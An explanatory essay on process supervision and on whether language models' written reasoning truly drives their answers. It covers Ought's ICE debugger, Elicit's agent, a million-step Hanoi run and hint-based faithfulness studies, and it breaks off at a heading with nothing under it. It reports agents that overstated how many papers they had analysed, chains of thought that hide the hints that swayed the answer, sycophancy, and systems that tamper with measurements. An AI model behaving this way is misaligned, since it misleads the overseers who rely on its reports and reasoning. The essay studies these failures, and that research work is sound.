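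Ought's main example concerns placebos, dummy treatments such as sugar pills that keep the participants in a trial from knowing whether they are getting the real treatment. Anyone deciding how far to trust a trial will want to know whether it had a placebo and what the placebo was. The program received the full text of a paper and had to answer both questions. Ought chose the task partly because it looked fairly easy.

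### A wrong answer and its cause

In the first version, a small ranking model picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant to the question. Then text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI language model, answered from that paragraph, with instructions to say so if the answer wasn't there.

One paper reported a trial of vitamin C infusions for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program failed to recognise that the trial had a placebo. The fault could have been in either step, so the developers looked at the text the first step had passed to the second, which was a paragraph of results comparing the vitamin C group with "the placebo group". Elsewhere, the paper explained that one group had received vitamin C in a sugar solution and the other had received "dextrose 5% in water only". The ranking model had missed this sentence. The language model had also made a mistake,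 because even a passing mention of a placebo group should have been enough for it to answer yes.

The first version misclassified 14 of the 48 trials in the test set. All 14 had a placebo, and each time the ranking model missed the clearest passage. In ten cases it found no evidence of a placebo.

### What ICE records

Ought built a debugger, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), to make this kind of diagnosis quicker. For each step a program runs, ICE records the inputs (including the full prompt), the output, any intermediate values the developer asked for, and the code that ran. It arranges the steps as a tree, so a developer can start from a wrong answer and open the branches that led to it. It can also list every run of a given step in one table, which helps when a program has called a language model thousands of times.

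ICE shows the input to each model call, though not what happens inside the model during the call. A developer can therefore check whether a step received anything that would let it bypass the earlier ones. In the first placebo program, the second step could have bypassed the first because it received the paper's title as well as the chosen paragraph, and a title can reveal a lot about a trial.

### The repair

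To improve the program, the team read papers and noticed how they decided whether a trial used a placebo. Almost every paper describes its arms, the groups that receive different treatments, and usually makes clear whether one is a placebo arm. Evidence also tends to be spread over many paragraphs, some of which contradict each other. The new version therefore had two branches, one that examined the arms and one that examined each paragraph separately.

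Ought published a simplified record of one run of the program, on a trial in which communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania received either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| What were the arms? | Azithromycin, placebo |
| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Verdict from the arms | Unclear |
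| Does this paragraph indicate a placebo? (once per paragraph) | Yes, unclear, … |
| Verdict from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Yes |

The third output is wrong. The program had already noted that the placebo came in an identical bottle, so participants should not have been able to tell it from the treatment. The final answer was right only because the paragraph branch outweighed the "unclear" answer.

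According to the records, this happened whenever the arms branch found a likely placebo. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the paragraph branch. Someone who read only this run would probably think the program reasons from the arms of the trial, because those steps come first and look sensible, but deleting them would have changed very little.

The new program classified 98 percent of the trials correctly, up from 71 percent. The team had the program collect several relevant paragraphs instead of one before describing the placebo, and the number of correct descriptions rose from 5 to 13 out of 20.

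The program's 98 percent was only slightly better than the 94 percent scored by a simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" (meaning participants know what they are getting), a difference of about two trials. The descriptions are better evidence of the program's ability, because the keyword rule got just 2 of the 20 right. A single prompt containing as much of the paper as would fit produced 6 correct descriptions, but text-davinci-002 could take in only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

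### Two more tasks

Ought used the same method on two other tasks. One was reporting adherence, or how well the participants in each arm of a trial kept to their treatment. The other was answering questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about papers on natural language processing.

| Task | Test cases | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
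| Report adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The adherence baseline is weak. The papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right 59 percent of the time. The first version scored lower because it missed this information in 51 of the 56 cases.

To measure how many of the errors came from the ranking model, the team supplied the right paragraphs themselves. Accuracy rose to 77 percent, so better selection could fix about half of the errors. They then replaced the ranking model with the language model. For each paragraph, the program measured the probability that the language model would reply that the answer was not mentioned, and it kept the paragraphs where that probability was low. This method found 76 percent of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9 percent.

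The QASPER result suggests that the repairs also helped with questions other than the one that prompted them. The team took the final adherence program and swapped in examples from QASPER without redesigning any steps.

All of this took a lot of human work. For the two medical tasks, two paid workers wrote a reference answer to each question, and an Ought employee then settled on a final one, usually after substantial changes. People also read the papers, diagnosed the failures and designed the new steps. Most of the gains came from helping a model with a short context find the right passages, which matters much less now that models can read many papers at once. The method of tracing a mistake to one step is now more useful than the scores.

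### The case for judging steps

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the Ought essay that discussed MuZero, explains why Ought wanted programs like this. It distinguishes process supervision, which judges a system by its individual steps, from outcome supervision, which judges it by its final results. Its examples of process come from outside AI. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Archaeologists date the oldest stone tools from the sediment around them, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time.

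Ought gave two reasons to build AI systems this way. First, some of the most important questions have no results to learn from, or none that arrive in time. For example, a developer would have to wait thirty years to train a system on the thirty-year consequences of a vaccine policy. Second, where results are available, a capable system may find ways to score well without doing what people want, for instance by tampering with the measurements.

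A step can be checked only if it has its own task. "Find the paragraph that describes the placebo" is such a task, and anyone with the paper can check the result without knowing whether the program's final answer was right. But if we trained the first program's two steps together and rewarded only correct final answers, the selection step might learn to guess from the paper's style whether there was a placebo, then pass on whichever paragraph most reliably led the second step to the same answer. The score would go up, but the chosen paragraph would no longer be evidence. Ought expected this drift from end-to-end training, and the selector that signalled a positive beer review with a full stop is an extreme case.

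The placebo work did not fully follow Ought's advice. Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers and used them to find the runs that needed repair. Results therefore guided the design, although a person changed one step at a time, for a reason, and without changing the step's purpose. A thirty-year forecast would have no reference answers to show which runs had gone wrong, so the developers would have to spot bad steps by reading them. The experiments did not test whether people can do that.

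### What readable parts cost

A program of a thousand parts may be no easier to understand than a trained network. Large software projects fail in ways that surprise their programmers, even though the programmers can read every line. If we know what developers trained a network to do, and on what kind of data, we may predict its behaviour better than that of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written rules.

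One reply is that explaining one answer doesn't require reading the whole record. In the vitamin C case, the developers only had to look at one paragraph and the model's response to it. Questions about the program as a whole are harder to answer. No single run showed that the arms branch was useless, and the team discovered this only by comparing many runs. ICE makes such comparisons easier, but someone still has to think of making them.

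Readable parts may also limit performance, because some judgements are easier to make than to put into words. In the adherence task, a paper might say that adherence was generally good and then give figures, and the program would report only the first part. The team added examples of good expert answers to the prompt instead of writing a rule about how much detail to include, and accuracy rose from 61 to 70 percent. But no written step now explains why an answer includes one number and leaves out another. A system that had to state such a rule would either need a person to work it out or do without the improvement.

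Reasoning in written steps should be least burdensome where the work is explicit anyway. A mathematician may find a proof by intuition, but others can check it without knowing how it was found. The same is true of much programming, and much office work is already done in writing. Explaining each adjustment in words would be a much greater burden for a system that controls a fusion reactor.

The history of machine learning also favours end-to-end systems. Researchers often call this the bitter lesson, after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to "crush" process supervision on performance unless better tools appeared. They hoped language models would eventually design the steps and diagnose the failures themselves,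 so that the method would improve as the models did.

Ought also hoped that a system with clear roles might keep them clear by having one part review every proposed change and reject any that would blur the roles, even if it improved the results. A commenter on Ought's post asked why anyone under strong pressure to improve the results would include that rule. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive because they are cheap. For example, a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, and many other products could use the same two networks. This is a plausible commercial reason to keep parts separate, but they could be separate without people being able to read what passes between them.

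### From fixed steps to programs that a model writes

Elicit is now a company run by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who also worked on the 2023 paper. In January 2025, Elicit's *Against RL* argued that reinforcement learning pushes models away from transparency by default. It also accepted the bitter lesson, and so ruled out any alternative that cannot turn more computing power into better answers.

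The company's product has changed accordingly. In early 2025 Elicit introduced reports that searched for papers, screened them and extracted data in a fixed sequence, and users could edit every intermediate step. It has since rebuilt the product around an agent, a language model that chooses its own actions. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the founders explain that the agent writes a program in a language Elicit designed. The program might screen 10,000 papers and then extract the same data from each one that passes. Ordinary software runs the program as written, so paper 9,999 goes through the same process as paper 5.

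People still design the basic operations, but a model decides how to combine them for each question. Stuhlmüller thought a workflow feature recently launched by Anthropic had similar properties, but had not followed it closely.

As an example of what can go wrong without such a program, Stuhlmüller describes asking several agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many they had analysed, models answered that they had not done all 100. Stuhlmüller blames training that rewards a convincing final report. This was an informal test by someone who sells the alternative. Still, a program that loops over 100 papers at least leaves 100 records that anyone can count.

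People can read the agent's program, and running it produces the result. But the program doesn't include the agent's reasons for choosing that plan, and it can't show how a model arrived at its reading of any one paper. Stuhlmüller acknowledges that the models reading the papers were trained based on outcomes. Elicit has kept process supervision only for the plan, not for the networks that carry it out.

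Elicit tests its agent on BioDecisionBench, its own benchmark of difficult decisions in drug development. The benchmark scores the reasoning behind the advice. In August 2026 the agent covered 76.7 percent of the key considerations, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 Max. The score measures how many of these considerations appear in the advice, but a report can mention a point that had no influence on its recommendation.

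The company also scores separate steps. Across 994 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence, Elicit reports 95 percent for finding papers, 97 percent for screening abstracts, 99 percent for screening full texts and 96 percent for extracting data. If each figure is the chance that a relevant item gets through that step correctly, and errors are independent, then:

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.88

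About one relevant item in eight would go missing or come out wrong, although every step scores at least 95 percent.

### A million steps without a mistake

Longer chains make this problem much worse, as they did for Ought's judges of film reviews. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 37 percent for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. This looks like a serious argument against splitting work into many small pieces.

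Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found that small pieces can also be the solution, because they make mistakes easy to catch. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so their 20 disks required 1,048,575.

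GPT-4.1-mini made one move per call. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model wrote the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

For each move, the system collected answers from separate calls until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the chance that the right answer wins is:

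1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | 100 steps, no errors | 1,048,575 steps, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

Each extra vote required in the winning answer's lead makes an error about a hundred times less likely, so even a huge task needs only a few more votes per step. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000, and a three-vote lead was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

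The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not always true. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused and circular. The system therefore discarded very long answers, along with any in the wrong format. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and taken disk 14, rather than disk 2, to be on top of a peg. If most of the answers had contained the same mistake, more voting would have made the system more likely to accept it.

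People supplied the whole plan by defining a step as one move and putting the strategy in every prompt. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A few lines of ordinary code could follow it. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they could think of one.

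The plan also makes the run understandable. Reading the moves at one per second would take twelve days without a break, but nobody needs to do that, because the strategy explains every move in a sentence. When a model makes up the plan as it goes, there may be no such summary, and a reader could face a million sensible steps without being able to see what they add up to.

Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt at having models supply the plan. In some calls, a model proposed ways to split a problem in two. In others, it voted on the proposals. The process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers without errors and six-digit numbers with about 95 percent accuracy. Multiplication is a favourable case, because schoolchildren learn a standard way to break it up. Meyerson and colleagues do not know whether some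 important problems are impossible to split into such small steps, or would take too much computation to split.

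## Anthropic's test of answering subquestions separately

The million-move puzzle showed that small steps can make a model's work reliable. In July 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, asked whether small steps also make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Their paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of writing out steps. They tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and now several generations old. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA mostly require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

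### One question, three methods

One of the sample questions is "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" Of these two rock bands, LostAlone has three members and Guster has four, although Guster started with three. The paper doesn't print the model's reasoning on this question, but if the model counts current members, the three methods would go roughly like this.

With a *chain of thought*, the model writes continuous text that names LostAlone's three members and Guster's four, notes that the numbers differ, and concludes that the answer is no. Given a short prompt for the most likely choice, the model then picks "No".

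With *subquestions in one context*, the model still writes everything in one go, but as questions and answers. It writes a question about how many members LostAlone has and answers "three", then writes the same question about Guster and answers "four". The same short prompt follows.

Answering *subquestions in separate contexts*, which the paper calls factored decomposition, uses several calls to the model. In the first call, the model reads the original question and writes the two subquestions. In another, it sees only "How many members does LostAlone have?" and answers "three". In another, it sees only "How many members does Guster have?" and answers "four". In the final call, it sees the original question, both subquestions and their answers, and picks "No".

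Some subquestions depend on the answers to earlier ones. For example, to find the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer, the model must first identify the scorer as LeBron James. It therefore rewrites the remaining subquestions each time it receives answers, and stops when it has enough to answer the original question.

The results, in percentages or percentage points, were:

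| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the steps short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under a biasing hint | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

### Accuracy

Every method's prompt included the same 14 worked examples. When these examples showed only answers, the model got 79.7 percent of the questions right. A chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points, while answering subquestions in separate contexts raised it by only 2.1. On the elementary science questions, the model got 85.7 percent right with separate contexts and 88.0 percent with no written reasoning.

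Some subquestions made no sense on their own. The instructions warned the model never to write "the teacher" without explaining which teacher, but it sometimes left out such details. It might then ask the same unanswerable question again. Ought's relay programmers had similar trouble describing a task for a stranger.

### Cutting the steps short

The other measures adapt tests from two earlier studies, one led by Turpin and one by Lanham. To see how much the model needed its steps, the team deleted all of them, then all but the first, then all but the first two, and so on. Each time, they asked the model for a final answer and checked whether it matched the one it gave with all its steps. The score is roughly the average percentage of answers that changed.

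Suppose that for questions with two subquestions, the answers match 50 percent of the time with no steps, 60 percent with one and 100 percent with both. The shortfalls are 50, 40 and 0, and joining them with straight lines gives:

score = ½ × (50 + 40)/2 + ½ × (40 + 0)/2 = 32.5

If the steps made no difference, the score would be 0. The scores were 10.8 for a chain of thought, 11.7 for subquestions in one context and 20.5 for subquestions in separate contexts. So the model relied on its steps most when it answered the subquestions separately.

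The low scores partly reflect easy questions. A model that is right 80 percent of the time without steps and 86 percent of the time with them must give the same answer at least 66 percent of the time, because it is right both ways at least that often. This would be true even if the model followed its steps completely whenever it had them.

### Inserting mistakes

In the next test, the team put a mistake into one step, let the model redo the later steps, and asked for the final answer. For example, changing Guster's four members to three should change the answer from "No" to "Yes". The team repeated this for three different steps in each piece of reasoning.

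The answer changed in 9.6 percent of cases when the model wrote a chain of thought, 28.7 percent when it answered subquestions in one context, and 33.6 percent when it answered them in separate contexts. Most of the increase therefore came from the question-and-answer format rather than from isolating the subquestions.

This differs from the result for cutting steps short, where the format made almost no difference. A step can influence an answer without being needed for it. With subquestions in one context, the model could usually reach the same answer without all its subanswers, but a wrong subanswer could still lead it to a wrong final answer.

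A chain of thought may also give the model more chances to recover from a mistake. In one chain about what happens to people who see a full moon, the inserted mistake was that they turn into werewolves. Two steps later, the model wrote that nothing special happens, and it chose the right answer, which can't have come from the corrupted step.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because only the separate-contexts prompt included an instruction, at the final step, to "defer" to the subanswers "on all matters". That instruction may account for some of the difference between 28.7 and 33.6, and for some of the extra sensitivity to cutting steps short. It can't explain the rise from 9.6 to 28.7, since neither of those prompts had it.

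Even 33.6 percent is low. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the corrupted reasoning and judged that over two-thirds of it contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that is also true of the reasoning done in separate contexts, its answers changed only about half as often as they should have.

### Adding a hint

The last measure tests whether something outside the written steps affects the answer. In one version, the user names an answer they think is correct, which is always wrong. In the other, the correct choice in all the worked examples is A, which might teach the model to prefer A. In the reasoning the team checked, the model never mentioned either hint. If a hint still lowers accuracy, the written steps have left out something that affected the answers.

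| Hint | Examples only, no written steps | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Every example has answer A | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The figures of −11.3, −16.0 and −3.6 are averages of these two tests. Nearly all of the drop comes from the user's suggestions. The other hint had little effect on any method with written steps, and the team attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

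When the model wrote subquestions in one context, suggestions lowered its accuracy by 29.1 points, more than with a chain of thought or with no written steps. Moving the subquestions to separate contexts cut the loss to 9.2 points.

This also changes what isolation costs. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy was about 65 percent with a chain of thought, 57 percent with subquestions in one context and 73 percent with separate contexts. If a share f of users suggest a wrong answer and the rest suggest nothing, separate contexts and a chain of thought are equally accurate when:

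81.8 − 9.2f = 86.0 − 21.3f, so f = 0.35

Above about a third, separate contexts are the more accurate method as well as the less biased one.

### What each call contains

To see why isolation helped and the format didn't, we can list what is in the model's context as it writes each part.

| What the model is writing | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
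|---|---|---|---|
| Subquestions | None to write | Question, hint, earlier subanswers | Question, hint, earlier subanswers |
| Steps or subanswers | Question, hint, earlier steps | Question, hint, earlier subanswers | One subquestion |
| Final answer | Question, hint, all steps | Question, hint, all subanswers | Question, hint, all subanswers |

Suppose the user asks about LostAlone and Guster and adds, "I think the correct answer is Yes." Guster had three founders and now has four members, so either number is defensible. A model biased towards "Yes" could write that three people founded Guster. The argument would look sensible, and a reader couldn't tell that the hint had determined which number the model used. The same thing can happen when the model answers subquestions in one context, because that context still contains the hint.

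In a separate context, the model sees only "How many members does Guster have?" The user's suggestion can't affect its answer to that question.

But the hint can still affect which subquestions the model writes. The call that writes them might produce "How many people founded Guster?" The isolated call would then correctly answer "three", and the final answer would be "Yes". The selector in DeepMind's system could have introduced bias in a similar way. The final call also has the original question in its context, so it could follow the hint directly. One or both of these effects probably caused the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

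The instruction to defer to the subanswers may also have made the final call less likely to follow the user. The context table gives good reason to expect isolation to help, but the team did not test isolation without that instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from isolation.

Answering subquestions separately can also reduce a user's influence for a bad reason. In another test, users described their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. The model disagreed with the user in 14.7 percent of its answers when it handled subquestions in separate contexts, compared with 4.7 percent when it used a chain of thought. A model unaffected by the user's views would disagree about half the time.

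Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as a gain in faithfulness. The model openly tried to match the user's views, so it wasn't hiding anything. It probably failed to match them with separate contexts because its subquestions didn't convey those views. A model answering a subquestion in isolation can't use anything the subquestion leaves out, whether that is a hidden bias or, as with Ought's film reviews, information it needed.

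### Do these measures show faithfulness?

Ought's conditions help distinguish what the tests measure. Inserting mistakes tests whether the steps cause the answer. Adding a hint tests whether the steps are complete, but only with respect to that hint. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, answering subquestions in one context was three times as sensitive to mistakes as a chain of thought, but more easily biased.

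The Guster example shows how this can happen. If the hint leads the model to write "three people founded Guster", changing "three" to "four" may well change the answer. The step would then pass the mistake test, even though the written reasoning leaves out why the model counted founders.

The paper combines the three measures, weighted equally, into a single faithfulness score, which ranks answering subquestions in one context above a chain of thought. Someone mainly worried about hidden influences would reverse that order. Answering subquestions in separate contexts scores best on all three measures.

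Even when the model answers each subquestion separately, nobody knows how it arrived at each subanswer. If it answers in an isolated call that Guster has four members, it might be recalling a fact or making a lucky guess. The written steps also don't show that the output was selected from several, or explain why it was chosen. The team sampled five outputs and kept the one that a separate model, trained on human preferences, scored highest.

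The model can also add reasoning in the final step that is missing from its earlier answers. One TruthfulQA question is when you should watch out for vampires. In separate contexts, the model answered that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, and that the time to watch out for them is during a new moon. The choices included "at night" and "you shouldn't, as vampires aren't real", but in the final step the model chose "in dark places". It may have reasoned that a new moon makes the night dark, but the record does not include that reasoning.

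In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested final steps more strictly. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate results, so after any edit to those results, only one answer is correct. In one task, a model checks a claim by answering yes-or-no subquestions and then gives a verdict. The researchers changed some of the subanswers and asked for the verdict again.

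Across 12 open models with their reasoning modes turned off, the original verdict matched the model's subanswers 72 percent of the time. The verdict matched the subanswers both before and after they were edited only 49 percent of the time. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, followed the edited subanswers in 12 percent of cases.

The models could judge 82 percent of these claims correctly without subquestions, so they had little need for the subanswers. Grades for chemistry answers, by contrast, depended on adding up points for separate items, and the three largest models lost only 6 to 13 percentage points when the test included edited items. Edits were also usually more likely to make a right answer wrong than to make a wrong answer right. Similarly, in one context with subquestions, a wrong subanswer could mislead a model that didn't need one.

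Firmer instructions helped only a little in Somov and colleagues' experiments. This is some reason to doubt that the instruction to defer explains most of the 2023 results, although the models and tasks were different. The problem mostly went away when an ordinary program worked out the verdict from the subanswers. That only works if somebody can write down the rule, which isn't possible for many questions.

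The tests may also be poor at identifying individual cases of unfaithful reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared them with its own labels for chains of thought from four models on two sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, the test that inserts mistakes scored between 6 and 32. The test that cuts the steps short scored between −15 and 39, with five of its eight scores below zero. Tests this unreliable for single chains might still rank methods correctly when averaged over 1,200 questions, but it would be risky to use them to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

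### The comparison with newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison, including the faithfulness tests, on newer models. The closest is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measures accuracy and whether the methods give the same answers. It tests nine models on 1,433 questions from six sets. The models had to answer from memory, either directly, with all the subquestions in one call, or with each subquestion in a separate call.

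These are the accuracy figures for HotpotQA:

| Model | Direct answer | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.3% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 68.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 72.5% | 70.7% |

Answering the subquestions in separate calls instead of one lowered GPT-5.1's average score across the six sets by 3.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.7. In 2023 the drop was 3.8 points. The close match may be a coincidence, because the questions were different and the newer study did not use multiple choice. But the results suggest that separating the subquestions still lowers scores, even with better models.

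Models have become better at answering without subquestions, however. In 2023, answering subquestions in separate contexts was 2.1 points more accurate than answering without written steps. The newer models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on average 3 to 4 points less accurate with separate calls than when they answered directly, though GPT-5.1 was set to reason before answering even then. Smaller models usually gained from subquestions, and Llama-3.3-70B gained about 11 points on average, whether it answered them together or separately.

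Madhwal and colleagues also removed both ways a hint could influence the answer in the 2023 design. They prepared the subquestions in advance and checked them by hand, and they used the answer to the last subquestion as the final answer. No call included the original question, so a hint attached to it could not have reached the model. But a person had to check the plan for every question. The study also did not test hints, so it does not show how much bias this design removes.

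It instead proposes using subquestions to check a direct answer. If the two methods disagree, the model says "I don't know", which avoids replacing good direct answers with worse ones. On some sets, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct answer was right, the answer from subquestions agreed with it more than 50 times as often as it disagreed, so disagreement was a strong sign of a mistake. When the methods agree, the user still receives the direct answer, and the subquestions don't explain how the model reached it.

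## Whether a reasoning model's written steps produce its answer

Answering subquestions in separate contexts blocks some of the ways a question can influence an answer without going through the written steps. Today's reasoning models have no such barrier. They write one long chain of thought with the question in their context throughout, and the question is still there when they write the answer. So there are two routes from one to the other:

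question → written steps → answer
question → answer

On the direct route, the model works out the answer internally and would give it even if the steps were different. Both routes can contribute to the same answer, and how much each contributes can vary by question.

### How much a chain of thought changes

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right when it writes a chain of thought, and 85 right when it has to answer at once. The chain raises the score by five points, but it may change more than five answers, because it could correct some and spoil others. With these scores, anywhere from 5 to 25 answers could change. On the other 75 or more, the model gives the same answer either way, so it doesn't need the chain there, but it may still use it.

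The gain in accuracy from a chain of thought can be a poor guide to how much a model's answers depend on it. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A chain of thought raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28 to 43 percent and left it at 96 percent on easy science questions. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, accuracy rose only from 42 to 43 percent. Yet cutting the chain short changed answers more often on these questions than on any other set except algebra, so the chain was changing many answers while barely raising accuracy.

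### Four ways to test the steps

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden hint | Add a hint that changes the answer, then look for it in the steps | The steps leave out a known influence | Any influence that nobody planted |
| Cutting short | Delete the later steps and ask for the answer | The model did not need those steps | Steps that the model used without needing them |
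| Inserting an error | Change one step and let the model continue | A written step can change the answer | Steps that mattered, if the model notices the error and corrects it |
| Resampling | Have the model continue many times, with and without a given sentence | How far the sentence shifts the odds of each answer | Why the model wrote the sentence |

In one of Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, 30 percent of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The share of all Huhulians with at least four is therefore 0.24 × 0.30, or 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6 percent, which was not one of the answer choices. It picked 4.67 percent.

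The altered step clearly affected the answer, but 4.67 percent doesn't follow from it. An answer can change just because the text has become confusing. A change to exactly the answer the altered step implies is better evidence that the model used that step.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of steps with rows of dots. Accuracy was no higher with the dots than with an immediate answer, so the benefit of a chain did not come merely from the extra computation that more words allow. On most of their tasks, larger models relied on their steps less than smaller ones did.

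### Hints that the steps leave out

Another 2023 study, led by Miles Turpin, made the hidden-hint test well known. The researchers arranged the choices in the prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

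Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models. When a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. These rates are low, but reasoning models still seem to do better than others. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such hints significantly more often. Barez and colleagues give its figures for two related models as 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

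In the largest test of this kind, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with and without hints. Hints given in words led the models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether each chain of thought included an acknowledgment of relying on the hint.

| Hint | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
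| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young thinks the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated in the meantime. Judging the same chains by a different method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3 to 98.9 percent, so no single percentage can measure how honest reasoning models are about hints.

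Someone who reads only the final reply would learn much less about what influenced it than someone who also reads the chain. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains but in only 28.6 percent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 percent of the chains and in none of the replies.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating silence about a hint as proof that the steps are unfaithful. A short text has to leave something out, and a hint may work through the steps even if they don't name it. To check, they measured the two routes separately. Let P be the probability of the hinted answer, the old chain be the one that the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain be the one that it wrote with it:

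direct effect = P(hint, old chain) − P(no hint, old chain)
indirect effect = P(no hint, new chain) − P(no hint, old chain)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hinted answer starts at a probability of 10 percent. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the chain written without it raises the probability to 30 percent, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but using the chain written with it raises the probability from 10 to 50 percent, so the indirect effect is 40 points. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the steps.

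Researchers gave three small models hints and kept only the chains of reasoning that seemed not to mention them. When the hint came from a professor, its indirect effect on the answer, through the written steps, was still above zero on every set of questions. When a data tag gave the answer, the direct effect, which bypasses the steps, was usually larger. However, the language model that searched for mentions missed about two-thirds of those that people found, so some of the chains the researchers kept probably did mention the hint.

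Zaman and Srivastava call such chains faithful. By Ought's conditions, the chains are causally responsible for the answer but incomplete. The same is true of a step that counts the founders of the band Guster to suit the user's opinion.

### Answers that come before the steps

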